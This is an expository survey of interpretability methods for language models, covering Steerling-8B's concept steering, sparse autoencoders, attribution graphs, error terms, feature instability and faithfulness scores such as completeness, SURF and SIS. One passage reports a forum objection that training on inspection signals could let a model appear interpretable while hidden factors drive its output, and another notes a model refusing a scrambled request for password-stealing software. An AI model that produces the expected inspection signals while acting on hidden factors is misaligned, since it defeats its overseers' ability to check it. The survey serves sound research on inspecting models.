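*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two ways to change a concept while the model generates text. A user can edit the concept's value in the concept module, and the exact formula then gives the effect on each logit. The user can also inject the concept by adding its direction to the model's state at the blank positions. According to the technical report, this happens in earlier layers, from a chosen layer onwards. The remaining layers transform the addition nonlinearly, so the resulting change in h cannot be calculated from the split, and every other concept and the leftover term may change too. The exact formula therefore does not predict the effect of injection.

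Injection works to some extent. Across 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, a language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2. Injection raised the average from 0.015 to 0.783, while writing quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. According to the technical report, in a version from before the final training stage, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team injected them. Guide Labs attributed this to the lack of injections in the model's training, which means the interventions failed their own validity condition. After the team added short training phases with injections, the average concept score on a separate benchmark rose from 1.072 to 1.247.

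Removing a concept can have effects that its name does not suggest. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the logits for "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell as expected, but those for "problem" and "breakpoints" rose, because the concept had been lowering them. The team now subtracts only the concept's positive contributions, which prevents these increases, but the label still doesn't indicate that the concept suppresses programming terms.

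In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs made the model safer by suppressing selected concepts or copying the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that". The share of test prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. This shows that the concept values influence what the model writes, but not that the concepts' names are accurate, because copying the whole pattern of a refusal could work just as well if none of the concepts had names.

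### Real or apparent interpretability

A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the training could make the model look interpretable when it isn't. It calls the concept loss "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model could learn to produce the expected signals while something else drives its output. The exact sum doesn't address this objection, because it holds regardless of what the concepts do. The benchmark results without the leftover term address it better, because the concepts then have to produce the output. But these results don't show whether the named concepts matter much, or whether the model uses them for what their names describe.

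Guide Labs argues for building concepts into a model largely by pointing to the weaknesses of reverse engineering finished ones. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024), the company's chief executive, writes that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. The technical report adds that many different explanations can fit the same finished model, whereas Steerling-8B's list of concept names stays fixed from one training run to the next. The fixed list makes models easier to compare, but another run could learn different directions for the same names, and would learn its 101,196 unnamed concepts from scratch.

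In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether the model could recognise patients who needed urgent care from short descriptions. Out of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 named concepts whose values differed most between caught and missed cases of that type, then edited those values in the concept module. The most successful setting, which switched the concepts off, corrected 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 that it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

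The test measured whether edits improved the answers, not whether they changed the logits as predicted, so it does not contradict the exact sum. It is evidence against the idea that users can readily fix mistakes by editing named concepts. However, the researchers chose the concepts by correlation, and a concept that differs between caught and missed cases may not cause the misses. They also describe Atlas as a list of medical concepts, although only about 8% of it is medical.

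The model's answers may also have been too unstable for a fair test. It caught 36% of the physician's cases. If every edit had just made it answer again with a 36% chance of catching each case, whatever its first answer, it would have corrected about 30 of the 85 missed cases and spoiled about 30 of the 47 correct ones. The results for random concepts are close to these numbers. Asking the model about each patient several times without any edits would show how often its answers change on their own.

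## Unnamed features and error terms in explanations of trained models

Most language models have no concept module like Steerling-8B's, so researchers have to break down the internal states of a trained model. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands or millions of initially unnamed features and an error term, the part of each state that the features don't capture.

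### How a sparse autoencoder divides a state

A sparse autoencoder first scores the state h against every feature in its dictionary and sets most of the scores to zero. It then multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ε = h − ĥ

Here z holds the feature values, σ is the step that sets most of them to zero, ĥ is the rebuilt state and ε is the error. The matrix W_enc holds the directions used to score the features, W_dec holds the directions used to rebuild the state, and the two b terms are constants. Training makes the error small while keeping few features active. One common design, TopK, keeps only the k highest scores.

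Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder can keep only one feature. The dot products of the state (3, 1) with these directions are 3, 1 and 2.6, so the autoencoder keeps the first feature. It rebuilds the state as (3, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). If the output weights for "yes" are (0.5, 0.5), the feature contributes 1.5 to the logit and the error contributes 0.5.

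People or language models label the features afterwards, and any feature that nobody can label remains an unnamed factor.

### Tracing an answer back through the layers

The sum above explains a logit only if the state comes from the last layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace an answer back through the earlier layers too, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce what each layer's neurons compute from their input, rather than to rebuild a state as an autoencoder does. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The experiment that replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California used this method.

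For each prompt, the researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. At every layer, they add an error equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They also freeze the model's attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's words, earlier features and errors. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt to the answer.

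When Claude Haiku 3.5 added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path computing the approximate size of the sum and another computing its last digit. The researchers then reversed the sign of the features for a final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as one would expect from the graph.

Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the method does not explain where errors come from. In one case, Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them.

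With the errors included, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model. As with Steerling-8B's leftover term, it would do so however bad the features were. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, notes that the match holds only for the prompt in question because the errors are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute without errors for a smaller, 18-layer model. The substitute's most likely next word or word fragment matched the model's on about half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts where the model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

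### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's words without passing through an error. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words, weighted by the node's influence on the answer, so nodes that receive some input from errors still get partial credit.

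Suppose an answer gets 70% of its input from feature A, 20% from feature B and 10% from an error term. Feature A gets 60% of its own input from the prompt and 40% from another error term, while B gets all of its input from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.62. The completeness score gives the answer a weight of 1, A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.2, so it is (1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1) / 1.9 = 0.80.

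These invented numbers are close to those for one of the real graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published for the 18-layer model:

| Method, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Both rows describe the same prompt, and neither is an average. The completeness scores are nearly equal, but separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which are more likely to pass through an error term. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path would keep 0.8² = 64% of the influence free of errors, and a four-step path would keep 0.8⁴ = 41%.

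*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reported replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are higher than Anthropic's, but the models and prompts differ, so they do not establish that the method has improved. The team also tried training transcoders to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy.

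Both scores count a feature as explained even if nobody can describe it, so a graph made entirely of unnamed features could score 1.0 on both. Like Guide Labs' concept contribution, they measure coverage with the unnamed factors included.

People also rarely look at the whole graph. The researchers remove the least influential nodes and arrows until the graph is small enough to read, and count whatever they removed as error. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left at the default setting. Part of the error in the published graph therefore comes from features that the method identified but the researchers chose not to show.

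The scores also don't measure how the model's attention is determined. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked "B" as the answer. Recognising 1945 as the right year depended on attention, which the method holds fixed, so even a graph with perfect scores would not have shown how the model did this.

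To test the graphs, the researchers changed features in the model itself. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. The effects of a change in the substitute and in the model were reasonably similar one layer later, but diverged much more over later layers. An explanation can therefore have a high completeness score and still predict the size of an intervention's effect badly.

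### What the error contains

Larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's biggest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The remaining error may consist of concepts the dictionary was too small to include.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well the original state predicts the error. In three models from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, they fitted weighted sums of a state's entries to predict its error. They report that these sums predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Across autoencoders and layers, the results ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size.

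A missing concept could produce this pattern. If a dictionary has no direction for the second entry of a two-number state, the error for (3, 1) is (0, 1) and the error for (3, 5) is (0, 5), so copying the second entry predicts the error perfectly. But an error can be predictable even when no concept is missing. An autoencoder that makes every state h 10% too small has an error of exactly 0.1 × h. Engels and colleagues found that this kind of shrinkage explained only part of the error they could predict.

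They also found that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same words in the same contexts as smaller ones. In the middle layers they studied most closely, with the number of active features fixed, larger dictionaries reduced only the part of the error that weighted sums could predict. The unpredictable part stayed about the same. This suggests that the predictable part contains concepts that a larger dictionary would learn, while much of the rest may never become features of this kind.

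Further tests supported the distinction, though the differences were small. The researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part cannot be treated as harmless noise.

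None of this identifies a particular missing concept. A rule that predicts the error from the state does not describe what the error represents, and the unpredictable part could come from the autoencoder's mistakes or from information that the model does not store as directions. The result is more useful as a warning, because the size of the error is predictable enough that a developer could flag inputs for which an explanation is likely to leave out a lot.

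Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the error. A slower, more careful choice of features for each state lowered the unexplained variation by 3–5% but barely reduced the unpredictable part. Features from earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so an attribution graph could trace some of it further back.

### When removing the error breaks the model

An error can be essential to a task even when the features seem to explain it completely. In a sentence that begins "The girl that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girl", not with the nearer "assistants". To study how Gemma 2 2B gets this right, researchers replaced the autoencoder errors at the last word with their averages over many sentences, in all but the final two layers. Performance fell to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and 0 is its performance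 when averages replace everything.

The researchers then kept the errors out but restored a small set of features around layers 18 and 19, out of 26, to their normal values. The score recovered to roughly 0.8. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to have come from helping to produce these later features. Information in the error term at one layer may thus belong to an identifiable feature a few layers later. But the recovery was incomplete, so the errors probably also affected the answer in other ways.

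Another possible explanation is that removing the error makes a state so unlike those the model normally encounters that later layers stop working properly, whatever information the error held. But when the researchers inserted errors from a sentence that needed the other verb form, the model moved towards that form. This suggests that the errors carried information about the sentence, although both explanations could be partly right. Repeating the restoration with the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separated would help to settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

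### Features of the model or of the method?

The same state can be divided into features in more than one way. The table below splits the state (3, 1) using two dictionaries, where the second has the same directions as the first but rotated by 45 degrees. The output weights are again (0.5, 0.5).

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (3, 0), contributes 1.5 | (2, 2), contributes 2.0 |
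| Feature 2 | (0, 1), contributes 0.5 | (1, −1), contributes 0 |
| Sum | (3, 1), logit 2.0 | (3, 1), logit 2.0 |

One explanation attributes the answer to two features, and the other attributes it to only one. Neither leaves any error, and both would pass an agreement test perfectly, so such tests cannot distinguish between them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can use data alone to identify the independent factors that generated it, unless the method makes further assumptions. Infinitely many other sets of factors, each thoroughly mixing the originals, would have generated data with exactly the same statistics.

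Sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few features are active at a time. If most states looked like (3, 0) or (0, 1), the first dictionary would need one active feature per state and the second would need two, so training would favour the first. Autoencoders may therefore succeed despite the theorem, depending on whether the model's own factors are sparse and whether sparsity is enough to single out one dictionary.

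Retraining a sparse autoencoder from different random starting values often produces different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting values. They paired up the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

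Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another responded to stray letters inside longer words. A convincing name therefore does not guarantee that a second analysis would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's states rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

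Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The number of features that contributed to "during" therefore depended partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

### How well do random features do?

An autoencoder can have a small error even when its list of features is mostly wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial states built from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the states. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the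 most common, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

The team then restricted autoencoders for real language models. The best-performing version required every feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. Its scores were close to those of ordinary autoencoders on how well a language model could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features detected known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and whether edits changed one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

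The restriction still left training plenty of room to learn, however. Directions only had to keep a similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points, so training could add a component of length 0.6 to the random component of length 0.8. That is a large addition in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions have a similarity near zero. Completely fixed random directions did worse. They scored about 0.6 for edits, which is still surprisingly high for random directions, and reproduced 58% of the variation in the states, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

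### What stays the same between runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, address the worry about random starting values in the most detail. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 features each), and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more.

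Removing stable features also damaged the rebuilt states and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose unequal numbers because unstable features were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned spelling fragments, capitals or punctuation. These results are averages, however, and a rarely active feature could still determine the answer in the few cases where it is active.

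Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the region of the state space they covered did. The two dictionaries in the table above show how this can happen, since both of their features differ but they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 were crowded into one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers accept that this does not prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

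An explanation could allow for this by reporting unstable features from the same region as one block. In the table, each feature's contribution differs between the two dictionaries, but the plane contributes 2.0 in both. The block would still have no name, but its total would depend much less on the random start than the individual contributions do.

Measuring stability can also reveal failures that description scores miss. The researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many features still received high scores for their descriptions, but few reappeared from one run to the next.

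More training does not eliminate the instability. After training on 10 billion words or word fragments, about 8% of features were still unstable. An older design that penalises the total activity of the features produced almost no unstable features, but at a similar level of sparsity it reproduced 83% of the variation in the states, compared with 89% for TopK. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reproduced the states almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and was more stable.

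Pooling requires several training runs, and it cannot show that the surviving features come from the model rather than the method. Every run favors common features, so all of them could be wrong in the same way. Anyone can measure how much a chosen direction affects an answer, and that effect is a property of the model, whatever the random start. But the method partly determines whether the state is divided along that direction or another that fits equally well.

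## How faithfulness is measured when part of the model is unnamed

Two dictionaries can divide the same state differently and both pass an agreement test, so no single number can show that a mixed explanation is faithful. Researchers use several measures that test different things.

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Completeness | How much of the model's accuracy could someone recover from the concepts alone? |
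| Surrogate faithfulness | Does a simple rule lead from the explanation to the model's output? |
| Sidechannel Independence Score | How often does the answer stay the same without the side channel's information about the input? |
| Agreement | Does the explanation predict what happens when someone changes an internal variable? |

### Accuracy recovered from the concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the completeness score. They train a small network to rebuild the model's internal state from the concept values, then let the rest of the model compute an answer from the rebuilt state. The score is

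η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Completeness is 1 if the concepts recover all of the model's accuracy and 0 if they do no better than guessing. One test used a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four automatically discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%.

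These concepts had no names at first. The researchers read the phrases closest to each one and found that two were associated with criticism and two mostly with praise. The completeness score would have been 0.97 even if nobody could describe the concepts, so completeness, like Guide Labs' concept contribution, can include unnamed factors.

Completeness compares accuracies, not individual answers. If the model and the rebuilt version are each wrong on a different 10% of reviews, completeness is 1, but they disagree on 20% of reviews. High completeness also doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. The experiments with random projections showed that a network can recover the original state from enough meaningless scores.

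Yeh and colleagues also divided the completeness score among the concepts, according to how much each one raises the score when added to different sets of the others. A concept for mild criticism received 0.306, slightly more than the 0.280 for a concept for harsh criticism, associated with words like "worst" and "awful". They then added typical phrases for each concept to the end of every review. The harsh phrases lowered the model's average rating from 0.516 to 0.103, while the mild ones lowered it only to 0.364. They suggest that the mild concept matters more for completeness because it identifies weakly negative reviews that the harsh one misses. A concept's share of completeness is therefore a poor guide to the effect of intervening on it.

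*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that identify birds. It subtracts the accuracy of a new classifier, trained on the concept scores that users see, from the model's own accuracy. For concept embedding models, the gap was 7.2 percentage points in one setting and 15.3 in a harder one. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a gap of 3.6 points, which the paper attributes to information that bypasses the concepts. But the standard design has no such bypass, so the new classifier may have learned a worse rule than the model's second stage. Any measure of recoverable information has this weakness, because a low score can result from either the concepts or the network that researchers trained to read them.

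### Whether the explanation leads to the output

Kumar and Ahuja object that readers of an explanation couldn't carry out the calculation behind its completeness score. Readers see a few concepts and their importances, while the score depends on a trained network with 500 hidden neurons. They call the rule that turns an explanation into a predicted output a surrogate. A complex surrogate can perform computation that the explanation doesn't describe, which raises the score without improving the explanation.

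Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), allows only a weighted sum:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} · s_{i,k}

Here s_{i,k} is the value of concept k for answer i, α_{i,k} is the importance the explanation gives it, and ŷ_i is the resulting logit. SURF compares these results with the model's output for every possible answer, using two error measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the logits. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

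Suppose the explanations of the invented classifier's two cases showed only the named concepts:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's logit | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Logit from the named concepts | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Error in the logit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error in the probabilities | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Same answer as the model? | yes | no |

The logit error is the same in both cases, although the explanation leads to the wrong answer only in case B.

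To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja used an image classifier with 101 classes and an explanation that reproduced its last layer exactly. They first replaced the importances with random numbers, then replaced the concepts too. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. The first three rows below show how often each surrogate's top answer matched the model's.

| | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
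|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network, as in completeness | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| State rebuilt from the concepts | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF's weighted sum | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF's error in the probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The learned network did far better with meaningless concepts than with the perfect explanation. It had about a million trained parameters, while SURF's surrogate had none. The method that rebuilds the state could not detect random importances because it does not use importances at all. The last two rows show why SURF compares the probabilities of all classes. With random importances, its surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but its probabilities were almost as wrong as those from a completely random explanation.

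Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. In a separate test on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's explanations were off from the model's estimate by an average of 3.7 years, and another method's were off by 32.6 years. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Part of the error comes from keeping the explanations so short, but four of the methods barely improved or got worse when concepts were added.

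Two of the methods have a remainder that makes their sums exact. Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero when measuring faithfulness because users cannot interpret it. This is a fair test of the concepts people see, but an explanation that reports a large remainder then scores no better than one that does not report it.

An uninformative explanation can also get a perfect SURF score. The explanation that scored perfectly in the experiment had one concept per class, and each concept's direction was the model's own weights for that class. A reader would learn only that the model chose a class because the state matched that class's direction, which is no more informative than the one decisive neuron. SURF also works only at the final layer, where the model actually computes a weighted sum.

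Even a small error in the rebuilt state can change the model's output, so the output needs to be checked too. Large weights can magnify small errors. If an entry is wrong by 0.01 and its weight is 100, the logit changes by 1. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a model had classified correctly and replaced each internal state with one rebuilt from concepts. With one existing method, accuracy on pictures of trains fell from 100% to 40%. When the researchers added a training penalty for changes in the predicted probabilities, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class they tested.

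### How often the answer survives without the side channel

Debot and Marra measure reliance on a side channel by running the model twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the input, so only the named concepts can carry information about it. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two answers match:

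SIS = E[1(y_x = ȳ_x)]

Here y_x is the normal answer for input x, ȳ_x is the answer from the second run, and 1(…) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For cases A and B, we can treat the unnamed factor and the leftover term as the side channel and set both to zero. In case A the logit falls from 2.0 to 1.2, so the answer is still yes. In case B it falls from 0.4 to −0.4, so the answer changes to no. One of the two answers stays the same, so the score is 0.5.

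A score from a test set is only an estimate. Debot and Marra give its uncertainty using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an estimate from n independent examples is off by ε or more:

P(|estimate − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a 95% interval, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(40) / 2n) = √(3.689 / 2000) ≈ 0.043 for n = 1,000

A measured score of 60% on 1,000 examples has an interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%. The paper's interval of 58% to 62% is too narrow, because with ε = 0.02 the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.90, which guarantees almost nothing. An interval of ±2 points would need about 4,600 examples.

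#### Results with and without training for the score

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two tasks. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models used facial attributes such as blond hair to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive. These attributes don't fully determine the labels. On MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits. The concepts identify each digit, so they determine the sum.

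Models trained only for accuracy scored low on both tasks. Even the models flexible enough to add the digits from the concepts alone still used their side channels, so a low score does not prove that a concept is missing.

The researchers then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions of the two runs. A developer chooses the penalty's weight based on how much accuracy they will give up for independence from the side channel. On MNIST-Addition, the flexible models reached high accuracy with little reliance on the side channel. Models that used a weighted sum could be accurate or independent, but not both. As in the stairway example, the rule depends on combinations, and a weighted sum of the digit concepts cannot identify the pairs that add up to 9. A model that chose among learned logical rules also failed at first, but became almost perfect on both measures when the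 researchers gave it rules from decision trees.

On CelebA, a weighted-sum model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, the largest weights in the rule for "young" moved from unnamed neurons to concepts such as gray hair. Two older ways of encouraging models to use their concepts raised the score less than the penalty did. One randomly switches off the side channel during training, and the other, like the method of Shang and colleagues, trains the concept part without the side channel.

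The comparison has a weakness because the two groups of models used different replacements for the side channel's content. The models with the penalty learned theirs in training, while those without it mostly received the average of the channel's normal content. A learned replacement can suit the model, but an average may be unlike anything the model has processed, so some of the difference in scores could come from the replacement. Debot and Marra also found that models trained with the penalty improved more when someone corrected their concepts. That test is better evidence that the penalty changed the models, because it leaves the side channel running normally.

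#### Where the score misleads

SIS can be high because one answer is common. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease, and uses its side channel to identify all 50. Without the side channel, it answers "no disease" for everyone. The answers match for 950 patients, so the score is 95%, even though every disease diagnosis depended on unnamed information. Scoring each answer separately would show this, with 100% for "no disease" and 0% for "disease".

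SIS also does not count changes that leave the answer the same. The side channel supplied 0.8 of the logit in case A, but SIS scores that case as if the side channel had contributed nothing. SIS cannot detect leakage either, because information hidden in a named concept remains available in both runs. Debot and Marra rounded their concept values to 0 or 1 to limit leakage.

#### Missing information and actual reliance

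An earlier score measures something that sounds similar. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define completeness as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts c give about the answer y, divided by the information that c and the input x give about y together. If the concepts provide 0.6 bits and adding the input raises this to 0.8, then C is 0.75. To estimate C, the researchers train a small network to predict the side channel's content from the named concepts, then compare how well the model performs with the predicted content and with the real content.

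The researchers tested C on bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task was to calculate a warning score from patients' vital signs. In both, C approached 1 as they added concepts. On the bird photographs, it reached 1 before accuracy with the true concept labels peaked. The researchers explain that some labels describe details a photo doesn't show, such as the colour of a bird's belly. These labels help identify the species, but the side channel can't get the missing details from the image.

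Havasi and colleagues suggest using C to judge how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra show that this can fail, because C stays high when the side channel only repeats or combines information from the concepts. In the stairway example, the two switch positions determine everything in the side channel, so C is 1. But the model whose logit is z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 gives the switches no weight. With both side-channel values set to zero, it always outputs "off", which matches its normal output for two of the four combinations of switch positions. If all four combinations are equally common, SIS is 0.5.

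The two scores are more useful together. A low C suggests that developers should look for missing concepts. A high C with a low SIS suggests that the concept list is adequate and the model needs a better rule or different training.

### Predicted and observed effects

An exact sum like Steerling-8B's guarantees agreement when a change is made at the model's last step, so the test is more informative when the change must pass through further layers.

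In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested two ways of predicting the effect of intervening on a sparse autoencoder feature, using four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. They kept the error term in place throughout. The first method used a regression, which fits a straight line between a feature's activity and the model's output across many prompts. The second used the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes when the state changes very slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change predicts the effect without running the intervention.

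When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. The regression was correct in only 17–35% of cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This may be partly because the regression used only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier.

The researchers illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature ranked first in an analysis of observed activity barely changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after the main analysis because it shows the contrast clearly.

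Guo and colleagues also prove that observed activity cannot, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose the two entries of a state, h₁ and h₂, are equal in every recorded example, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). A model that computes 2h₁ and one that computes h₁ + h₂ then give identical outputs, however many such examples are recorded. But raising h₁ by 1 and leaving h₂ alone adds 2 to the first model's output and only 1 to the second's.

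Agreement requires predicting both the direction and the size of a change in the model's output, and the size is harder to predict. The gradient describes the effect of only very small changes, so predictions based on it can be wrong when a strongly active feature is removed. Reports of agreement should therefore include the errors for the changes that users will make.

### Zero, average or another input's value

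Removing part of a model's state requires putting another value in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including zero, the average over many inputs, the value from another input chosen at random, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be zero.

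The choice can change the result completely. Suppose the invented classifier's unnamed factor and leftover term together contribute +0.8 on nine inputs out of ten, including cases A and B, and −1.7 on the tenth. Their average contribution is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.55.

| Replacement for the unnamed part | Case A | Case B | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2, yes | −0.4, no | 0.5 |
| Average, +0.55 | 1.75, yes | 0.15, yes | 1.0 |
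| Value from a random input | yes 90% of the time | yes 90% of the time | 0.9 |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the unnamed part with zero shows whether the named concepts would produce the answer by themselves. Replacing it with its average shows whether the answer depends on how its value for this input differs from that average. Here the unnamed part pushes most inputs towards yes by the same amount, so the average preserves most of the push and the score is 1.0. That score alone doesn't show that the named concepts in case B point to no.

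In this example the contributions go straight into a sum, so any replacement gives a meaningful total. Deeper in a network, a replacement can produce a state that later layers have never processed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the components needed for one task. When it replaced the other components' outputs with zero instead of their averages, it had to keep more components to maintain performance.

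Averages can be unnatural too. If a side channel always contains (1, 0) or (0, 1), to select one of two rules, then the average (0.5, 0.5) selects neither. Even values from real inputs can form an unnatural state when combined. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural states, and every natural state lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin.

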